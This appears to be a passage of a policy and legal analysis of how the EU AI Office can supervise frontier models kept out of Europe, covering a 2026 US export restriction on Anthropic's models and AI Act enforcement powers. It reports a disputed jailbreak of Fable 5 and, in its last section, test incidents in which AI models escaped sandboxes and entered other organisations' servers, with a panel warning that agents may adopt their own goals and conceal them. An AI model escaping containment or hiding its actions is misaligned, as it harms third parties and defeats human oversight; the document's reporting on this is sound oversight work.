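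The same reasoning applies to version 5.1. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, and mythos.one reports that Anthropic describes it and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. If Europeans could buy Fable 5.1, the Act probably covered Mythos 5.1 when ENISA failed to get it. A model can be covered by the Act even if Anthropic refuses to share it with a particular agency.

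### Access to defend and access to supervise

European officials asked for access to Mythos for two purposes that need different arrangements. They wanted organisations such as banks and hospital networks to be able to find their own security flaws before attackers do, and they wanted supervisors to be able to assess how dangerous the model is and whether its developer has kept the risks acceptable.

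Defensive use requires many organisations to have the model and run it on real systems. Anthropic's view of EU networks is disputed because scanning an institution's computers produces a list of its weaknesses, and the model that compiles the list runs on an American company's service. Organisations can get part of the benefit without access. When Microsoft uses Mythos to help repair Windows, its European customers receive the update too. But they don't get the same benefit for software that only Europeans use, and they can't use Mythos to check their own configurations.

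A small team is enough for supervision, and it can work on simulated networks, as AISI did. But it needs more than an ordinary customer gets: access to the version with the fewest safeguards, notice of new versions when partners receive it, and freedom to report bad results. AISI got early access and published its findings through cooperation with the company, not through a power to impose corrective measures.

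OpenAI's offer included the AI Office, but Osborne presented it mainly as a way to help institutions, utilities and other infrastructure defend themselves. Anthropic likewise invited ENISA into a programme for defenders. The AI Office, not ENISA, supervises providers under the AI Act, and Regnier's September statement did not mention any access for the Office.

BDM mistakenly places ENISA's testing under Article 55 of the Act, which it describes as giving regulators a right to examine models. Article 55 imposes duties on providers, while the power to demand access for an evaluation belongs to the Commission. Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests the access was negotiated.

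ENISA can still help with supervision by passing its results to the AI Office, if its agreement with Anthropic allows this. But those results will cover Mythos 5, and the American partners could already use Mythos 5.1. AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview showed how much an update can change a model.

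## June 2026: the United States bars foreign nationals from two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners three days earlier. Until then, Europeans had gone without Anthropic's most capable models because of the company's choice of partners, but now the US government was restricting their access. Its rule would also have applied to a European regulator that wanted to test the models.

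### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

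Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing new models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government, points out that this fits badly with what Commerce then did. The two are probably legally compatible, because the disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, which Commerce used.

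Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Commerce had often used them to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", or face criminal and civil penalties.

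A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A German engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5, while a German colleague with permanent residence did not. Whether the AI Act applies depends on where a company supplies a model, not on the user's nationality.

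According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

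He did not explain which facts justified either of them.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Spencer Fane's lawyers write that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Even a login check would have missed many foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a customer's internal tools could pass requests from foreign employees to the model through the API.

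### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, later told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that such letters, unlike licence applications, did not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

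Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so.

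Anthropic has the better evidence about the reported jailbreak, because it named the models that reproduced the result and the government published nothing. That doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind safeguards, and a bypass that exposes only minor abilities may still give reason to doubt that the safeguards will withstand a more effective one. Anthropic itself expects somebody to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

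### Is using a hosted model an export?

For the licence rule to be lawful, giving someone access to a hosted model must count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an exchange.

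The main objection is that users of Fable 5 receive only answers and no technology, because they never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department took much the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill called the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

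The stated legal grounds are also narrower than the restriction. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but Lutnick's letter applied even to a hospital in Denmark. The emerging-technology power has its own procedure for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Two Democrats and two Republicans signed a letter asking whether Commerce had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

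*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis written three days after the letter, argues that the government plausibly has the authority it claims, and that this authority applies most clearly to the models' weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees, not its customers.

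Commerce could make two further arguments for extending the control to customers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might meet that definition. Commerce could then defend a complete ban as a precaution by arguing that the filters don't reliably block such answers. It could also point to distillation, since a foreign laboratory could copy a model from its answers.

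Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a good reply to the distillation argument. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The possibility of extraction is therefore not enough to make something a release. The argument about dangerous answers is harder to dismiss, but it would better justify controlling particular outputs than banning everything a foreigner might ask.

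No court decided whether the rule was lawful, so Commerce can claim the same power again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the rule but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework.

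### Permission for named partners and the end of the rule

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the full restriction.

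The approved organisations were American, so a French engineer working at one of them could use Mythos 5 but the French government could not. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the release as GPT-5.6. The US government was now influencing who first received models from two American developers, through a licence rule in one case and by agreement in the other.

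Commerce withdrew the rule on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, without defining either condition.

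Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations. It was still "coordinating" with the US government about its other partners, domestic and foreign. European organisations therefore still depended partly on the US government for access after the legal restriction had ended. However, no public evidence shows that the US government delayed ENISA's access, which came in September.

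### The Commission's reply

The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He said the problem was shared and that the Commission was examining the consequences for European users. He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

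Regnier's objection was political. He asked for equal treatment of allies rather than for the Commission's own access to the models, and he did not accuse the United States of breaking any particular law.

### Could European evaluators have tested the models?

Commerce lifted its rule on 30 June, and the AI Office did not gain its power to demand access to a model until 2 August, so US and EU law did not conflict in June. The next such rule could overlap with that power. The answers below are inferences from the texts, since neither government has published a position on the conflict and no court has ruled on it.

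Under a rule worded like the June letter, a provider would need a US licence to let the AI Office's staff in Brussels use the model, because they are outside the United States and most of them are foreign persons. The letter contained no published exemption for public bodies in allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security provides one exception to section 744.22, but it covers items for the US government's own official use.

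| Who would test the model | Position under a rule like that of 12 June |
|---|---|
| AI Office staff in Brussels, through an API | Licence required, though a court might find that no export takes place |
| AI Office staff in Brussels, with the weights or source code | Licence required, on much firmer legal ground |
| A US citizen working for the Office in Brussels | Licence required, because the rule covers every destination |
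| A US citizen working for the Office from the United States | Probably no licence needed to run the tests, but perhaps for sending working attack code to Brussels |
| A European employee of an approved American partner | Allowed to use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but only through the partner |

The fourth arrangement is the most promising. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it could choose Americans who would work in the United States and send back only their findings. But the AI Office would depend on people it could not easily supervise, and they might have to leave out the most important technical details. Hosting the model on European servers would not help, because the June letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

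Otherwise the provider would have to apply for a licence. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply, but the four members of Congress still had to ask what criteria Commerce would use and how long a decision would take. Licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so a request to give one European evaluator access could involve more agencies than the decision to bar all foreign nationals did.

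EU law does not clearly excuse a provider in this position. The Code of Practice allows providers to redact documents for national security, but this allowance does not cover access to a model, and the Act's provision on evaluations has no matching exception. Under section 734.12 of the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, complying with either US or foreign law does not excuse a breach of the other.

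A provider's best defence would be to apply for the licence at once and offer the AI Office whatever testing the United States permits. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent breaches. A provider could plausibly deny intent and negligence if the United States had refused it a licence, but not if it had never applied.

### Does withdrawal end a provider's duties?

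In its statement of 30 June, Anthropic confirmed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which largely rules out the possibility that Fable 5 was a smaller imitation. Both versions therefore came under the Act on 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale in Europe.

Withdrawing the models three days later probably did not end Anthropic's duties. This too is inference, because the Act has no provision on withdrawn general-purpose models. A model enters the market only once, so withdrawing it cannot undo that. A provider also cannot regain the exemption for research models by returning a model to the laboratory, because the exemption covers models only "before they are placed on the market", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. The representative's ten-year duty to keep the documentation also continues after a model is withdrawn.

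A provider's duties on security and incidents should continue for as long as it keeps the model, even after withdrawing it from the Union market, and especially if customers elsewhere still use it. Thieves can still steal the weights, and evidence may emerge that someone used the model in an attack while it was on sale. A provider could argue that the Act regulates models on the Union market, and that a withdrawn model is no longer there. This argument has some force when the withdrawal is permanent, because information for companies building products on the model loses its purpose once nobody in Europe is doing so, and the Code's six-monthly updates apply only to models on the market.

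The argument is very weak for a suspension that lasted 18 days, during which the company kept trying to restore access. Between 26 and 30 June, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic still had to assess the model's risks under EU law. It probably did not have to do this for Mythos Preview in April. A developer that expects a US licence rule therefore has a reason to delay its European launch, because even three days of sales can create duties that continue after the product stops being available.

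## August 2026: the AI Office gains its powers

On 2 August 2026, one year after the duties on GPAI models began to apply, the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It could now demand the kind of access its officials had flown to San Francisco in May to request. But the new powers apply only to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing the model on the EU market.

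Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce these rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers but can't use them themselves.

### How a case starts

The AI Office monitors providers on its own initiative, but others can prompt it to act. The scientific panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the condition for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

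Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a separate channel for anonymous reports from people who work with providers. That channel may be the most useful one for models kept abroad because, unlike the AI Office, employees know who uses an internal tool.

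### Requests for information

The AI Office would normally start by requesting information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can request the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider or its representative must reply. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

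The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request, but doesn't have to.

### Testing the model

After consulting the board of member states' representatives, the AI Office can evaluate a model either to check compliance when the answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate EU-level risks from a model with systemic risk. In the second case, the wording of Article 92, as published by the European Commission, does not require the Office to suspect a breach or send questions first.

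The Act mentions access through an API and to source code but leaves the details to a later regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) supplied them and entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers began. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can cover:

- the API
- the source code and the weights
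- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

Employee-level access matters because some developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models that comply with any request, as Kwon and Casper describe. A tester with only the public product learns how well the safeguards work, but may learn little about what the model could do without them. Access must still suit the evaluation's purpose, so a question about copyright paperwork would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

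The provider may not hamper the tests with technical limits, and the Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is a sensible precaution, because a provider that could read the test questions could train its model to pass them. But then nobody outside the Commission would have a record of what the testers did with a model that can write attack code.

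The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It normally invites applications and can keep a standing list, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert in writing. Experts must have adequate security and keep what they learn confidential.

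Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent evaluators can assess the most advanced models. The rule on contracts could reduce the number further, since developers also hire these evaluators. But the Commission only has to take past contracts into account, so it can still appoint an evaluator who recently worked for a developer.

### Mitigation, withdrawal and interim measures

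If a provider falls short, the Commission can request changes under the European Commission's *Article 93*. There are three kinds:

1. The provider takes measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for instance by completing its documentation or appointing a representative.
2. The provider mitigates a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
3. The provider restricts supply of the model, withdraws it or recalls it.

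The first kind leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Unless the provider agrees to better safeguards, the AI Office therefore has to test the model before it can require them. The third kind is the harshest, yet oddly it only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

In product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall brings back products that users already have. For a hosted model, both mean cutting off European users. A recall can achieve little once users have downloaded the weights, because the provider does not control the copies.

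The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures include preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

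This power is the closest the EU comes to a veto over a model's release. A provider could object that it appears only in the implementing regulation. Article 101 authorises the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and blocking a product is arguably more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction and that the regulation only speeds this up. The objection is serious enough that the first provider to face an interim ban would probably raise it in court.

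The Commission might also have to wait until a model is on sale before acting. A developer that hasn't launched in Europe has usually not breached anything, because it can appoint its representative and finish its evaluation as late as the day before launch. The main exception is a missed notification, which the Commission could rely on to stop a launch.

### A fine for a provider with €10 billion in turnover

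Suppose a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion refuses to let the AI Office test its model. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum here would be €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

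The same maximum applies if a provider breaches the Act's rules for GPAI models, fails to answer a request for information or answers it incorrectly, or doesn't carry out a measure under Article 93. In each case, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, which would be €100 million here, but Article 101 has no such lower maximum. Those figures match the Act's separate penalties for giving authorities false information about AI systems.

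The actual fine may be far lower, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also take into account the provider's commitments, including those in the Code of Practice.

Before fining the provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and experts can see the Commission's file. If the provider challenges the fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

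The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is ongoing, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. A provider can't escape a fine for past conduct by leaving the European market.

Article 101 authorises only fines. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies, only where it explains how to set the amount of a penalty. A rich company that refused access could therefore pay the fine and keep refusing, although the Commission could try to fine it again.

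### The powers against a model that stays abroad

Each power depends on what else the company sells in the EU. The answers in this table are inferences from the legal texts.

| Power | Unrestricted version of a model on sale in the EU | Separate model from a company that sells other models in the EU | Model from a company that has placed no model on the EU market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Yes | Yes, if the question bears on the company's compliance | No |
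| Evaluation and access (Article 92) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | Yes, after an evaluation | No | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Yes, but only for supply in the EU | Nothing to withdraw | Nothing to withdraw |
| Fine (Article 101) | Yes | Only for breaches that concern its other models or a valid request | No |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 belongs in the first column because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5. So from 2 August, the AI Office could probably have demanded the same access to Mythos 5 that Anthropic's employees had, instead of negotiating for it as ENISA did. There is no public evidence that the AI Office made such a demand.

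The case in the second column is harder. Suppose Alder, the imaginary US developer, sells an older model in Europe and gives a new one, trained separately, only to its American partners. Article 91 covers information needed to assess "compliance of the provider with this Regulation", which is wider than compliance of one model. The AI Office could reasonably ask Alder whether the two models share a training run, whether its European staff use the new one, and whether its contracts keep partners from selling it in Europe. The answers would show whether Alder is ignoring any of its duties.

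Alder could object that Article 91 applies to the provider "of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and that Alder isn't the provider of the new model. This objection is weak if the Commission asks whether Alder has placed the model on the EU market, but much stronger if it demands the model's full test results. The power to evaluate is narrower still, because the Commission can request access only to the model concerned.

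If Alder sells nothing in the EU, it can ignore the AI Office's letter. An alert from the scientific panel would not change this, because the powers the Office could use in response also apply only to providers. The Office would need a partner, a customer or an anonymous employee to provide evidence that Alder had entered the EU market.

For a model headed for the EU market, the AI Office's power to evaluate it before release depends on when the developer becomes a provider. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not mention release. If a developer becomes a provider once it intends to sell in the EU, as the notification duty seems to assume, the Office could evaluate the model then, but if it becomes one only on the day of launch, the Office has to wait until launch.

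Withdrawing a model would do little to prevent harm that starts abroad. If the Commission made Alder withdraw a dangerous model, Europeans would lose access to it, but Alder's American customers and anyone who stole their passwords could keep using it.

### What leverage is left

The Commission has more influence over a company that sells other products in Europe. Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute argues that a breach is itself grounds for a fine. The duty covers only the Commission's exercise of its powers under the Act, so it doesn't create a right to test an unrelated model. But it makes refusing to discuss where its models are in use risky for a provider.

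The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 also gives the AI Office powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can order the company to keep documents, and it can impose daily penalties. The sentence that sets the limit on these penalties is unclear, but the most natural reading is 5% of average daily turnover. On that reading, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could face about €1.4 million a day.

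Articles 91 to 93 do not authorise the AI Office to inspect a company's premises over a model alone. An inspection of Alder's Dublin office over its European chatbot might find evidence that staff there use the unreleased model, and the AI Office may use what it collects for any purpose under the Act. But an inspection must have a stated subject, and the AI Office may not use one power to avoid the limits on another. It couldn't search the Dublin office over the chatbot's labels merely to find out about a different model.

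The authorised representative is useful mainly because the AI Office can send it questions. It must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the law, which puts some pressure on the provider, since the provider can't lawfully launch another model in the EU without a representative. But Article 101 lets the Commission fine only providers, so the representative doesn't have to pay if its client refuses. The representative may also have no documents on a model that the provider never meant to sell in Europe.

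The Code of Practice gives the Commission grounds to ask about models outside Europe, at least those that belong in a signatory's Framework. A breach of the Code alone can't lead to a fine. But if the Commission fined a signatory for something else, and the signatory had kept its most capable model out of its Framework, it could expect little credit for its commitments under the Code.

A binding commitment under Article 93 is a more promising possibility. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer measures against that risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations in the same way. In the competition case *Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted that such commitments may go further than what the Commission could have imposed.

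If the same reasoning applies here, a provider under investigation for a model it sells in Europe could promise to tell the AI Office about releases to American partners, or even to let it test those models. The commitment would have to address a risk at EU level, and a model that can attack European networks from Texas plausibly poses one. But the company has to offer the commitment. A fine for breaking it is less certain than it would be for an AI system, because Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, does not list broken commitments as grounds for a fine, as the Omnibus does for AI systems. The Commission can still reopen the case under the implementing regulation.

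Fines are based on worldwide turnover, so income from American partners raises the maximum, even though the model they use can't itself be the reason for the fine. If the company with €10 billion in turnover earned €1 billion of it in the EU, a fine of €300 million would equal 30% of its annual EU sales. If it earned only €200 million there, the fine would exceed a year's EU sales, and leaving the EU might look cheaper than complying. The threat of a fine is therefore most effective against companies with large European sales.

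### Collecting from a company without EU assets

A foreign company may sell API access to European customers without owning anything in Europe. The Commission can fine it as a provider, but if it doesn't pay, there are no assets in Europe to seize.

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can enforce a fine on a company through the civil procedure of the member state where it collects the money. The Commission would ask a national authority to confirm that its decision is genuine, then use that country's enforcement system. Depending on national law, it could seize bank accounts, shares in a subsidiary, or money that European customers owe the company.

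When a company has no office or bank account in the EU, the most likely target for collecting a fine is the money its customers owe it. A large customer in Frankfurt that pays quarterly may owe millions at any given time, and a court could order it to pay the Commission instead. This would yield little if customers paid in advance by card.

Collecting a fine in the United States would be much harder. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines. The Commission could try to negotiate payment, but it couldn't count on a court in California to order it.

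However, the implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to enforce a fine once the decision is final, and each attempt by the Commission or a member state to collect it restarts the period. Unlike the period for imposing a fine, this one has no overall limit, so a company that wanted to open a European office years later could still owe the fine.

None of this helps against a company that has never placed a model on the EU market, because the Commission has no basis for fining it.

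### The first requests

The European Commission planned to start with talks rather than fines. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and adds that this approach does not change in August. The Commission had held such dialogues with providers since 2025 and meant to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

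The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, so he has direct knowledge of the requests but also a business interest in stressing the burden. He writes that the AI Office expected companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

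Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they went to some developers of the most advanced models but not to all providers, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients. The Commission wanted to know:

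- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor use once a model is available to the public

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

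Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine. Article 91 doesn't require a second request. The two steps may come from other parts of EU law, where a "simple request" creates no duty to reply. Mätzler says these letters carried that title, and the Omnibus uses the term in this sense for AI systems. Article 91 has no such category, so a provider that ignored the first letter would be taking a risk.

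Virkkunen's list has no question specifically about models that companies withhold from Europe. The questions on theft come closest, because a developer's most capable unreleased model is the one most worth stealing. Later requests concerned incidents during model testing.

The preference for dialogue helps when a model stays abroad, because the AI Office can talk to a company whether or not it is a provider. The Office had been meeting Anthropic under the Code long before it could demand anything. But a company that gives a vague answer in an informal meeting risks nothing under Article 91. If the Office sends no formal requests to the developers in closest contact with the Commission, it may get fewer enforceable answers from them than from any others.

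Outside groups wanted a firmer start. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". SaferAI also signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers with confidence. EU enforcement was already meeting political opposition. President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

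Christoph points to the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues they made platforms take the law more seriously. By that standard, requests after three weeks were quick.

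### How many people do the work

Reports from the summer of 2026 give different staffing figures, partly because they count different groups:

- **Before August:** The whole AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
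- **28 July:** Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.
- **30 July:** A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. In the same article, Touzet puts the number working on enforcement at about 35.

Figures for the safety unit's staff range from 36 to more than 40, and the sources do not explain the difference. The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, which is probably the fairest estimate of how many could work on a case against a model's provider, though some also have other duties.

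The Commission also wanted 38 additional posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes this expansion as already under way, but according to Soares it was a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific and fits the budget procedure better, so the extra staff were probably not at work in August.

The safety unit was therefore well under half the size of the technical staff at Britain's AISI, which has no providers to regulate. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone. Touzet advised concentrating the existing staff on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Those companies are also the most likely to have a model they haven't released in Europe.

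## October to December 2026: incidents during testing and the first dispute over reach

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about models that had broken into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. The Act excludes testing before release, so lawyers disputed whether it applied to the incidents. The answer also matters for models that developers keep abroad because, like a model under test in California, they have no European customers.

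### The incidents

OpenAI disclosed the first of the two main cases on 21 July. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, two models left a sealed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters the next day that both developers had briefed the Commission. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers these cases and a fourth. It explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 was one of the models involved.

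Other cases came to light around the same time. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that in May OpenAI models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. She also reports Google's disclosure that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. In early September, MLex (2026) reported another OpenAI incident, which affected a German website and was the case most clearly linked to the EU.

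The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its default interpretation was that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The first point may matter more for the legal dispute, since it suggests that ordinary precautions could have prevented the breach.

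### What the AI Office asked

Virkkunen gave two speeches on enforcement in October, one of them on 9 October to the Act's scientific panel, which had convened a special meeting on loss of control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she described requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered three topics, starting with security, which included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she also called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents.

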